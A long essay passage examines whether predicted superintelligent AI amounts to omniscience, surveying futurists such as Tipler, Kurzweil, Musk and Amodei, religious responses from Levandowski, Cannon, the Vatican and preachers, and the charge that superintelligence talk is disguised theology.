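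Tipler also promised the resurrection of the dead. He calculated that a human being can be in at most about 10^(10^45) different states. Because that number is finite, a computer with unlimited memory could simulate every possible person, including everyone who ever lived. It could do this without any information about who had lived, just as a list of all ten-digit numbers includes your friend's phone number without showing which one is hers. So if the dead came back this way, their return would not be evidence that anything had kept a record of them.

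#### What happened to the cosmology

The argument depends entirely on the universe collapsing, which it probably won't do. In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that exploding stars in distant galaxies were fainter, and so farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This meant that the expansion is speeding up. Physicists call the cause dark energy, and in the simplest account of it the universe expands forever. Surveys in 2024 and 2025 found hints that dark energy may be weakening, which would make a collapse in the very distant future somewhat less unlikely. But Tipler's argument would still need a very specific kind of collapse, one that living things control.

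Tipler made predictions that measurements could refute. He said that the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe expands, should be at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Current measurements range from about 67 to 73. He predicted that the Higgs boson would have a mass of 220 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), give or take 20, but physicists found it in 2012 with a mass of 125 GeV. The mass of the top quark did fall within the range he predicted.

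Tipler kept his theory and proposed that life would stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion by destroying ordinary matter on a vast scale, through a rare process that particle physics allows. An ordinary cosmologist would conclude from the acceleration that life may not last for ever, but Tipler assumes that life will last for ever and concludes that something must stop the acceleration. The cosmologist George Ellis had already called the theory pseudoscience in 1994, before anyone knew about the acceleration.

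Freeman Dyson had suggested in 1979 how life might think forever in a universe that never collapses. It would hibernate for longer and longer periods and use a fixed fraction of its remaining energy each time it woke. If it used half each time, it would use ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … of its supply and never run out. Accelerating expansion is a problem for this plan too, because the plan needs ever colder surroundings and the expansion stops the universe from cooling to absolute zero. Even if the plan worked, it would not produce omniscience, because a mind could spend an infinite future calculating the digits of π and learn nothing else.

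### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would match human intelligence within about fifty years and then replace us as our descendants. He also imagined a computer made from a neutron star that could bring back the dead by simulating the surface of the Earth atom by atom and running history forwards and backwards. He thought future archaeologists with advanced instruments would use surviving traces to reconstruct people in almost perfect detail.

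Moravec's simulator is close to Laplace's intellect, but at key points it makes random choices and produces various plausible histories. It can't determine which one happened unless a surviving trace settles the matter. Moravec hinted at knowledge of the whole past, but the machine he describes would not have it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more explicit about God. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that monotheists describe God as having infinite knowledge, intelligence, beauty and love, and that evolution produces more and more of each. He concludes that evolution moves towards God, though "never quite reaching this ideal." Asked in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." That reply is much better known than the book's qualification, which rules out omniscience. Finite knowledge, however fast it grows, remains infinitely far from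 infinite knowledge, as Laplace had noted about the human mind.

Kurzweil's most famous number is also finite. He predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so it would buy 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the human total.

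A machine doing 10^35 calculations per second would have an enormous advantage over people at anything that more calculation helps with, but that figure doesn't measure how much the machine would know.

Scholars of religion, including Robert Geraci, have compared both men's writing with older stories about the end of the world. Neither man says that a machine will know every truth.

### Altman, Andreessen and Gawdat

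Sam Altman of OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in November 2023 that his company's real product was "magic intelligence in the sky". He was explaining that customers reach one underlying product through ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. The phrase is a metaphor for a utility, and "sky" alludes to cloud computing, though out of context it sounds like a description of heaven. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that the industry was building "a brain for the world". This is also a metaphor, and it doesn't imply omniscience, since brains are often wrong.

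The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closer to the traditional attribute of omniscience. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he promised every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful". Taken literally, infinite knowledge and infinite compassion are divine attributes. But Andreessen also insists in the essay that AI is only mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster. He means that the tutor will know far more than a child needs and will always be patient.

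Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and a universal problem solver. The philosopher's stone was supposed to turn lead into gold, so the image suggests power rather than knowledge. When Andreessen does discuss knowing everything, he is hostile to the idea. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers, and he attacks experts for "playing God with everyone else's lives". He doesn't discuss in the manifesto whether a sufficiently powerful AI could be the planner that Hayek thought impossible.

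Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's experimental laboratory, told *The Times* in 2021 that "we're creating God". He had been watching robot arms learn to pick up toys. After many failures, one arm gripped a yellow ball and held it up to the camera, and soon all the arms could pick up nearly anything. In *Scary Smart*, published the same year, Gawdat expects AI to be a billion times more intelligent than people by 2049 and compares the gap to the one between Einstein and a fly. But he also describes AIs as children and urges everyone to be good parents to them, because he thinks they will learn their values from how people behave. This advice assumes that AIs have something to learn, which an omniscient being would not, so Gawdat's "God" is a figure of speech about power and speed.

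### Musk on worship

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spoke about AI and God for almost an hour in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from *Tablet Magazine* released on 1 December 2026. The host, Liel Leibovitz, asked whether people were making an idol of AI. According to InfoVaticana's Spanish-language report *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk answered that if they weren't yet, they probably would, and that someone would inevitably worship it. He said that people worship practically anything and that a superintelligence will seem more or less divine. His prediction was narrower than headlines such as Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* suggested.

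This is a prediction about worshippers. It could come true of a machine that knows very little, and people have worshipped rivers.

Musk also told an old joke in which researchers build cleverer and cleverer AIs and ask each one whether God exists, until one answers that he does now. The joke goes back to Fredric Brown's very short story *Answer* (1954), in which engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask the combined machine the same question. After it replies, a man runs to switch it off, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch. The story's punchline depends on the machine's power and hardly at all on what it knows.

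Other parts of the conversation make the godlike reading harder to defend. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of long extracts, includes an exchange about Google co-founder Larry Page, who Musk has said used to describe something like a "digital god". When Leibovitz asked why this had disturbed him, Musk replied that he was disturbed by the lack of concern about safety, not by the idea itself. He then compared a superintelligence looking at human nations to people taking notes as rival groups of chimpanzees fight and make up. Primatologists know a great deal that chimpanzees don't, but they still can't predict which animal will start the next fight, and they presumably take notes because they have more to learn. Musk also wants to keep humans around as a fallback, because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds will be.

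When asked about Tesla's humanoid robot, Musk compared people, not the machine, to gods. "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods," he said, as quoted in The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says there is a 'good chance' humans are created* (2026). "Gods" here means makers rather than all-knowing beings, since Tesla's engineers do not know everything even about Optimus.

Musk also compares AI with human intelligence in his forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was confident AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and he gave a similar estimate in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. On *God Coded* he said that machines using even part of the sun's energy could have about a quadrillion (10^15) times the intelligence of all human brains together. A rough calculation gives a number of that size. The sun puts out about 4 × 10^26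 watts, and eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10^11 watts. At the brain's efficiency, the sun's whole output would therefore power about 2.5 × 10^15 times as much thinking, and more efficient machines could do as much with a fraction of that energy.

Musk comes closest to calling AI omniscient when he says, in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026), that intelligence on this scale would "solve everything you can possibly think of". This covers only problems people can state, and Musk considers the ones nobody has thought of to be the important ones. He told Leibovitz how much he owed to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a giant computer works out that the answer to everything is 42 and nobody knows the question.

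### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei is at least as hopeful about AI as most of these people, but much less inclined to describe it as a god. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a country could know vastly more than anyone alive, but its members would still learn through discussion and experiments.

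Amodei rejects two extreme views. On one, such a system would solve every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. On the other, it would add very little, because shortages of data and the slowness of institutions already hold progress back. He borrows a question from economists, who ask how much one more worker or one more machine adds to output. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, he asks how much more intelligence adds to a task and what runs short once there is plenty of it. His list has five items:

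- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
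- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and clinical trials slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law or hurt people to get round them.
- *The laws of physics.* Nothing travels faster than light, and, as Amodei puts it, "Pudding does not unstir."

To see how strong the first limit can be, suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for cells, animals and patients. If the thinking were a hundred times faster, it would take about two weeks, but the project would still take slightly more than six years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another two weeks.

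An omniscient mind would face only the last two limits on Amodei's list, since knowing everything does not let anyone travel faster than light or force a regulator to skip a trial. It would not need experiments, because it would already know their results, and it would not lack data or be hindered by chaos. The first three limits apply to a superintelligence because it has to find things out, and they describe fairly exactly how it differs from an omniscient being.

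Amodei expects intelligence to get round many of these limits over time, though never the laws of physics. For example, an AI could help build a bigger particle accelerator, develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal studies, or improve the way trials work. He pictures AI in biology as a virtual biologist, not just a tool for analysing the data people give it. It would choose experiments, direct the people or robots who carry them out, and invent new instruments.

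Amodei is optimistic about biology because he thinks a few major discoveries drive more than half of all its progress. He guesses that there is about one a year, usually a tool such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he thinks more talent could raise the rate at least tenfold. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Presumably someone cleverer would have noticed sooner. The evidence is suggestive but mixed, because Amodei also says that many discoveries came late when other scientists failed to support promising work, and more intelligence would not necessarily have helped with that.

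Amodei accepts that AI will probably be used to make better AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because the same shortages apply. By January 2026, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own next generation without help, as he wrote in a passage that Lockwood quotes from Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The two statements are compatible, because an AI could excel at designing other AIs and still have to wait for cells to grow in its experiments.

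#### Amodei on religious language

Amodei says the religious tone of some public figures was one reason he had avoided writing about the benefits of AI. He complains that they talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handed, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he considers it dangerous to see practical technical goals in essentially religious terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he makes the same complaint about pessimists and warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the loudest, used language that put people off, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 and 2026 politicians were more interested in the opportunities than in the risks.

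These objections concern the effects of religious language, and someone could accept all of them and still think that a machine will be all-knowing. Amodei gives his reasons for doubting that in his list of limits. He doesn't always avoid religious language himself. *Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone, much as providence was supposed to, and near the end Amodei calls his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty".

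### Whether intelligence is the only bottleneck

The optimists disagree most about what will be scarce once intelligence is abundant. Andreessen's manifesto proposes putting intelligence and energy into a feedback loop to "drive them both to infinity", and treats most of the remaining obstacles as bad ideas that people could drop. Kurzweil expects progress to flow around regulation like a stream around stones. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes intelligence and energy as the two long-standing limits on human progress, and says that with plenty of both "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else." Good governance covers much of what Amodei means by constraints from humans. Amodei thinks the pace of progress in each field depends on whatever is scarcest there.

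The more enthusiastic view fits some fields. Mathematicians can prove theorems by reasoning alone, without experiments on cells or patients. Programming is often similar, because a program can be tested in seconds. Someone who judges AI mainly by its progress in these fields will see intelligence solve one problem after another and may expect the same in medicine.

But medicine involves facts that nobody has observed yet. If a company announces that its AI will cure a disease within a week of being switched on, it has to explain how the AI could predict what a new drug will do to a patient's liver after a year. There might be good enough evidence in existing records, or in a simulation that experiments have already shown to be reliable. Otherwise the prediction is a guess, and someone will have to test the drug for a year to find out.

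## Religious responses: worship, comparison and the charge of idolatry

Religious writers disagree about whether anyone should describe a machine in words once reserved for God. A few are happy to, and one engineer founded a church based on the comparison. Others, including the Vatican and some Protestant preachers, call it idolatry. Academic theologians and philosophers of religion have begun to compare what AI systems know with what believers say God knows. Little in any of these positions depends on a machine knowing everything.

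### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and then Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. He told the state of California that it would "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and improve society by understanding and worshipping the Godhead, according to Live Science's *Church that Worships AI God May Be the Way of the Future*. He told the US tax agency much the same, according to Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

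In 2017 the magazine *Wired* brought the church to public attention. Levandowski told its reporter, Mark Harris, that by a god he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not something that makes lightning or causes hurricanes, and he asked what else anyone would call such a thing. Like Good's definition, this compares the machine with people, but it adds a number. Harris pictured the machine using the world's phones and sensors as sense organs to hear and see everything. That sounds more like omniscience, but even a microphone in every pocket would not pick up events at the bottom of the sea or in the future.

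Levandowski's reason for worshipping the machine doesn't require omniscience either. He expected control of the planet to pass from people to something smarter, and he wanted the change to be peaceful and the new ruler to know who had helped bring it about. The ruler would only need to remember who had helped. An omniscient ruler would also know which worshippers had joined as a form of insurance, so the plan might work better if the ruler knew less.

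The church held no regular services. Levandowski dissolved it at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation. He revived the church in 2023, after a prosecution for stealing trade secrets and a pardon from Donald Trump, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023). He said that "a couple thousand people" had joined to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. But in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he also presented it as a way for people in rural America to understand the technology and influence how companies build it, which are secular aims.

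### Cannon's superhuman God

Levandowski said that a future machine would be a god, while Lincoln Cannon, a technologist and philosopher, says that God is a superintelligence. Cannon is a leading Mormon transhumanist. Mormon transhumanists combine the faith of the Latter-day Saints with the hope that people will use technology to outgrow their biological limits.

Cannon (2017), in *Theology May Become a Science of Superintelligence*, argues that some of the best minds of earlier ages worked on superintelligence for centuries but called it God. People who argue about the subject today tend to think they are the first to do so. He suggests that theology may prove to be the forerunner of a science of superintelligence, as astrology was of astronomy and alchemy was of chemistry.

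Theologians can offer people who study superintelligence a useful stock of careful distinctions, such as the one between omniscience and infallibility, and long practice with puzzles about prediction and free choice. Most of this work was about a being without limits, so anyone who applies a result to a machine has to check it again. Astrologers left astronomers centuries of recorded planetary positions, and alchemists left chemists their stills and acids, but theologians have no agreed observations of a superintelligence to pass on.

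The God Cannon believes in is easier to compare with a machine. In the notes to his podcast, *Lincoln Cannon*, he cites Mormon scriptures that describe a God who has a tangible body and works within a community of Gods. He adds that God changes, and his main example is Jesus, who "received not of the fulness at first" but grew into it. For Aquinas, God has no unrealised potential and so nothing to learn. Latter-day Saints have argued since the nineteenth century about whether God still gains knowledge. Brigham Young, the church's second president, believed that he does, but the apostle Orson Pratt disagreed.

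In *God is Superintelligent Posthumanity*, Cannon (2015) says that Mormon scripture makes the connection between God and superintelligence "pretty much explicit". He defines superintelligence as intelligence greater in every way than that of its evolutionary ancestors, and posthumanity as the evolutionary descendants of humanity. Neither definition includes knowing everything. In *Religion and Superintelligence* (2015), he also says that logic and physics set some limits on any intelligence. His comparison works fairly well because his God resembles an extremely advanced person more than the God of the classical doctrine, such as Aquinas's, who would be much harder to compare to a superintelligence.

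### The New God Argument

Cannon and Joseph West first formulated what they call the New God Argument in 2008, and Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, sets out the latest form. Cannon says plainly that it does not prove that God exists. It is supposed to show that people who trust in humanity's superhuman future should also trust in something that may qualify as God. Slightly shortened, the steps are:

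1. *Courage.* Our civilization probably will not become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman one.
2. *Alignment.* Either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization we probably will centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
3. *Decentralization.* As a superhuman civilization, we probably will decentralize power.
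4. *Compassion.* So superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. *Simulation.* Either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization we probably will not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
6. *Fecundity.* As a superhuman civilization, we probably will create many such worlds.
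7. *Creation.* So a superhuman civilization probably created our world (from 1, 5 and 6).
8. *God.* So superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are, and one of them probably created our world.

Each half of the argument offers three options and rules out two. In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (2025), the philosopher Marek Wójtowicz checks the logic of the 2022 version, which has the same structure, and finds that it works only if "probably" means a chance of more than 50%. A claim and its opposite cannot both have a chance above 50%, because their chances add up to 100%. But in surveys people use "probably" for anything from 45% to 85%. If a 45% chance counts as probable, a fair coin will probably land heads and will also probably land tails, so calling one outcome probable no longer rules out the other. Cannon could fix this by writing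 "more likely than not".

Even with this repair, someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that a compassionate creator probably does not exist. Suppose there is a 60% chance that superhuman civilizations are more compassionate than we are and a 60% chance that one of them created our world. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. But the first may make the second less likely, because a compassionate civilization might hesitate to create a world with our plagues and wars. The chance of both could then be as low as 20%.

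Most of the doubt about the first half concerns alignment. Cannon argues that superhuman beings who share power would have to cooperate so much that their cooperation would be practically indistinguishable from compassion. Wójtowicz finds Cannon's earlier defence of this idea hardly convincing, and asks towards whom these beings would be compassionate. Beings who can destroy one another have a strong reason to cooperate, but this doesn't give them a reason to be kind to anyone weaker. For example, millions of strangers cooperate peacefully in human societies that also keep billions of chickens in cages.

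The second half generalizes Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. Suppose a civilization lives through its history once and then creates 999 emulations of it. Only one of the thousand histories is the original, so someone who cannot tell which one she is in should put her chance of being in the original at one in a thousand. This assumes that the people in the emulations are conscious and that she should treat every history as equally likely to be hers, both of which philosophers dispute.

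None of the eight steps is about what Cannon's creators know. They could presumably look up any fact about the world they were running, but they might have to run it to find out what happens next, like the programmer who cannot say what move her chess program will play. Aquinas's God knows the world by causing it, whereas Cannon's creators might cause a world without knowing what will happen in it.

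### The Vatican on idols

The Vatican rejects the likeness between AI and God. In January 2025 two of its departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence approved by Pope Francis. Paragraph 104 describes artificial general intelligence as hypothetical and reports that some people speculate it could have superhuman abilities. It adds that as society drifts away from God, some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning. Paragraph 105 calls putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak or at least seem to. The note concludes that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself".

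In these two paragraphs, the Vatican says very little about what a machine could know. It describes AI as fallible and lacking many capabilities specific to human life, which is not quite the same as denying that AI could be omniscient. It does not deny here that machines might one day far outperform people, and it sets no limit on what they might find out.

The Vatican uses two biblical arguments against idols. One is that idols can't do anything, since they have eyes but do not see. The other, from the Book of Wisdom, is that a person is better than the idol he made and worships, because he has life and it never has. The first argument gets weaker as machines become more capable. But a believer could make the second even against a machine that knew every truth, because anything people build, however capable, is a creature's work and so the wrong thing to worship.

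Paragraph 105 also calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", partly because people train it on material that people produced. This is a fair description of AI's origin, but it would not follow that AI can know only what people know, because pupils sometimes come to know more than their teachers. The Vatican says earlier in the note that AI systems can suggest solutions their programmers did not anticipate.

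Elsewhere in the note, the Vatican claims more generally that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. It borrows from Aquinas the distinction between *intellectus*, an immediate grasp of the truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. The note says that human intelligence includes both and belongs to the whole person, including the body, while most current AI relies on statistical inference. A footnote adds that a future system that appeared truly intelligent would still be intelligent only in a functional sense. This claim is about what produces the answers, so no examination result could refute it, and it doesn't help anyone predict how good the answers will be.

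The note quotes a line from St Paul that goes further than its two paragraphs on idolatry. Paul writes that if he understood all mysteries and all knowledge but did not have love, he would be nothing. On this view even omniscience would not make a machine worth worshipping, so anyone who accepts it has little reason to argue about how much machines will know.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie the promises of AI. The pope then discusses human limits and the heart, and says that the authentic "more than human" is found in grace. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who had signed the earlier note, helped to present the letter and explained that some forms of posthumanism even propose replacing humanity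 (Fernandez, 2026). The pope answers that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed" and must not deny what makes it itself. He points to people who made history more human, including Mother Teresa, Dorothy Day and Marie Curie, and to parents and nurses whom he calls martyrs of everyday life.

Of these, only Curie is famous mainly for what she discovered. As Fernandez presents it, the pope's warning is about giving up on being human, and it applies whether the replacement would know everything or only somewhat more than people do. If "surpassed" meant only knowing less, the warning would come too late, since any encyclopedia already contains more facts than its readers can remember. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), published two months earlier, takes a similar position, responding to transhumanism and posthumanism by starting from the body each person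 is given and from life as a gift to others.

### Protestant preaching

Protestant preachers also warn of idolatry, usually about AI that people already use. One example is the app Text With Jesus, which uses OpenAI's ChatGPT to let Christians exchange messages with simulations of Christ and the apostles. In 930 AM The Answer's *Texas Pastor Warns of Idolatry Amid Increase Usage of Idolatry Among Christians*, a pastor says AI will come to "feel more like a personal deity that seems all-knowing".

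By saying "feel" and "seems", the pastor is describing the effect on the person holding the phone. A chatbot can have that effect without knowing much. It answers nearly every question in the same fluent prose, including the questions it gets wrong. Experimenters can measure how far people defer to such answers, but strong deference would not show that the answers were true.

Christianity Today's *Will AI Make Us Like Gods?* offers material for sermons and starts from statements by AI's promoters. It quotes Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who expects that artificial superintelligence "will evolve into Super Wisdom" and contribute to the happiness of all humanity. The title recalls Genesis 3, where the serpent tells Eve that if she eats the fruit she will be like God, knowing good and evil. In this version, the users hope to become godlike themselves, and the machine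 is closer to the fruit than to God.

The Washington Stand, an evangelical news site, compares AI to the tower of Babel and to the idol of a carpenter whom Isaiah mocks for burning half a tree as firewood, then carving the other half into a god and asking it to save him. Isaiah's mockery depends on the wood being useless, whereas an AI system may well help a sick person who asks. The commentary instead argues that the deepest danger is people no longer depending on God where they ought to. A very helpful machine could also lead to this, and probably faster than a useless one.

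religionprof (2026), in *Religion And Rogue AI*, puts the priority in a single sentence. The blogger's big concern is that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine, and not that AI will become sentient and rebel. Yudkowsky and Soares would reverse the order. The two fears are compatible, though, and neither needs an all-knowing machine.

### Prediction and foreknowledge

Some scholars ask how a machine's knowledge differs from God's. In *The algorithm and the almighty*, Madero (2025) notes that AI systems predict human behaviour more and more accurately, and asks what would distinguish divine omniscience from "algorithmic foreknowledge" if those predictions became precise enough.

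An omniscient being differs from even an extremely accurate predictor partly in how much it gets right. Suppose a system predicts each of your decisions with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets a hundred decisions in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An omniscient being gets every decision right, for everyone and for all time, and also knows every truth that has nothing to do with decisions.

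The other part concerns the possibility of error. The puzzle about Jones and his lawn arises because God cannot be mistaken. A forecasting machine can be mistaken. If it predicts that Jones will mow, he can still stay indoors and the forecast will have been wrong, so the puzzle does not arise.

Madero also worries that accurate predictions expose how far human behaviour follows patterns, and that this strains the idea of radical freedom. It may, but if the patterns leave no room for freedom, they left none before anyone built a machine to find them. Moderate predictability seems harmless, since a regular customer still chooses her lunch even when the waiter knows what she will order.

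Madero suggests that philosophers of religion might shift their attention from God's factual predictions to God's moral understanding or relationship with people. There may be good religious reasons to do so, but the success of forecasting software isn't a very strong reason, because the software covers only a small part of what believers say God knows.

Michael Kuznetsov, of Karazin University in Kharkiv, takes a similar shift further in *Divine Omniscience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He includes a table of how AI imitates each divine attribute and what its limitations are. Under omniscience, he writes that AI processes all accessible data and makes predictions that seem prophetic, but lacks wisdom. It has *scientia* without *sapientia*, or information without understanding, whereas God's knowledge is personal and loving and includes mystery. He also compares God with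 companies that build detailed profiles of their customers. These companies may know more about people's habits and weaknesses than people know themselves, but their knowledge lacks benevolence.

Kuznetsov concedes too much at the start by calling AI's grasp of data "near-omniscient". All accessible data is a tiny fraction of all truths, because nobody records most of what happens. He then has to put the whole difference between God and the machine into wisdom and love. These matter a great deal to a believer, but they make the comparison hard to test, since no success or failure at prediction would count for or against it. He concludes that AI inadvertently reaffirms the divine by showing what a machine lacks. A reader who doesn't already believe in God could agree about everything the machine lacks without drawing that conclusion.

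Kuznetsov also revives a comparison by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener discussed Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned from experience to play better than its maker. Wiener saw a precedent in the Book of Job, where God makes a wager with Satan, a being God created. God could lose a genuine contest, but a God who knows every truth knows from the start who will win. The comparison between God and an engineer therefore works best if God is not omniscient, which is roughly Cannon's position but not that of classical theology.

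### Learning from data and living in time

The contrast between AI and God is sharper in the classical doctrine than in Madero or Kuznetsov. An AI system learns about the world from data and takes time to work out what the data imply. On the classical view, God knows without learning from data or taking time to reason.

Aquinas illustrated the first difference with the builder of a house and a visitor to it. The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides had made the same point in the twelfth century. His *Guide for the Perplexed* compares God to a craftsman who knows how every part of a water clock will move because he designed it, while onlookers learn something new from each movement.

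An AI system that learns from data is an onlooker. It would be more like a craftsman in relation to things it had designed itself, so the distinction between maker and onlooker does not exactly match the one between God and machines. But a machine did not design the world, and even if it had designed a clock, it would have to check whether a wheel had jammed.

The difference about time creates a problem for believers, which Muslim thinkers identified early. Avicenna, who died in 1037, held that God knows particular things only "in a universal way". On this view, God knows that a certain kind of eclipse follows certain movements of the heavens, but does not know it first as coming, then as happening and then as over, because God's knowledge would then change. The theologian al-Ghazali attacked this view in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* (1095). He objected that such a God would not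 know whether a particular man, Zayd, had obeyed God, and counted the doctrine as one of three that put a philosopher outside Islam. He proposed instead that a single unchanging knowledge covers an event before, during and after it happens.

Kretzmann, who imagined the patient with amnesia, raised the same difficulty in 1966. A being who knows everything always knows what time it is, and the time keeps changing, so either God's knowledge changes or there is something God does not know. Defenders of a timeless God reply that "it is now noon" states no fact that a complete timetable of the universe would leave out. Whether or not they are right, being outside time isn't simply an advantage for a knower, since anyone inside time can find out that it is noon by looking at a watch.

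The contrast protects God's uniqueness because forecasting machines, however accurate they become, will not be doing what Aquinas and Maimonides say God does. Their success therefore does not threaten the doctrine. But the contrast does not show that the doctrine is true, because describing how God would know things is not evidence that God exists.

Maimonides held that God's knowledge and human knowledge share only a name, as a river bank and a savings bank do. If he is right, it makes no sense to say that God knows more than a machine. Aquinas thought that words such as "know" apply to God by analogy, which leaves some room for comparison. A preacher who calls AI a poor imitation of divine knowledge needs Aquinas's view, because an imitation has to resemble the original in some way.

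The contrast is much less effective as a way of deflating AI. It refutes anyone who literally credits a machine with God's kind of knowledge. A machine's dependence on data also has practical consequences, since it cannot forecast next month's weather without precise enough measurements. But human experts also learn from data and reason over time, and nobody thinks less of a good doctor for that. A machine that worked out a bank's passwords by slow inference could still use them to break in.

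## The charge that superintelligence is theology in disguise

Many critics say that talk of superintelligence is religion under another name. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski calls the fear of a self-improving machine "Religion 2.0" in a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarizes. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (2026) describes a cult waiting for "omniscient and omnipotent beings". The charge can mean that the picture of superintelligence resembles religion, that it comes from religion, or that people's conclusions about superintelligence depend on something borrowed from religion. Critics often treat these claims as one, but each needs different evidence.

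### Resemblance, descent and dependence

The seven-day week shows that one of these claims can be true without the others. It resembles the week in Genesis, and it spread across much of the world with religions that keep a weekly holy day. But a train timetable that repeats every seven days works for passengers who think Genesis is a myth. If a preacher argues that nobody may work on the seventh day because God rested on it, however, the argument fails without the premise about God.

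To show that superintelligence resembles theology, a critic has to find likenesses that most other big stories about the future don't share. Promising a better world isn't enough, since political parties do that too. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) points to the creed-like tone of Andreessen's manifesto, where he repeats "we believe". That likeness is real, but rewording the manifesto would remove it without changing any of his forecasts.

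A critic who claims that an idea descends from a religion needs to show how it was passed on. Tipler is an easy case because he took the term "Omega Point" from Teilhard and said so. Without such an acknowledgment, the best evidence is an odd shared detail that two people would be unlikely to invent separately, or a picture that appears only where the religion has been.

To show that an argument about superintelligence depends on an idea borrowed from theology, a critic has to remove that idea and check whether the conclusion still follows. Tracing the idea's history can't establish this.

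### Geraci on apocalyptic AI

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed case that ideas about AI resemble religious ones and descend from them. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) describes early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers as feeling alienated in the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and expecting to live there in purified bodies. He finds the same three features in popular books on robotics and AI, above all those of Moravec and Kurzweil.

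*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares ancient apocalyptic texts with the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, God is about to defeat the evil powers that make good people suffer. Sin has tainted human beings, so they need glorified, angelic bodies before they can enter the new kingdom. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the trouble is the body itself, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They predict that people will soon copy their minds into machines and live on as software, and that computers will bring back the dead by simulating them. The ancient writers trusted God's plan to bring about these changes, while Moravec and Kurzweil trust evolution and the exponential growth of technology.

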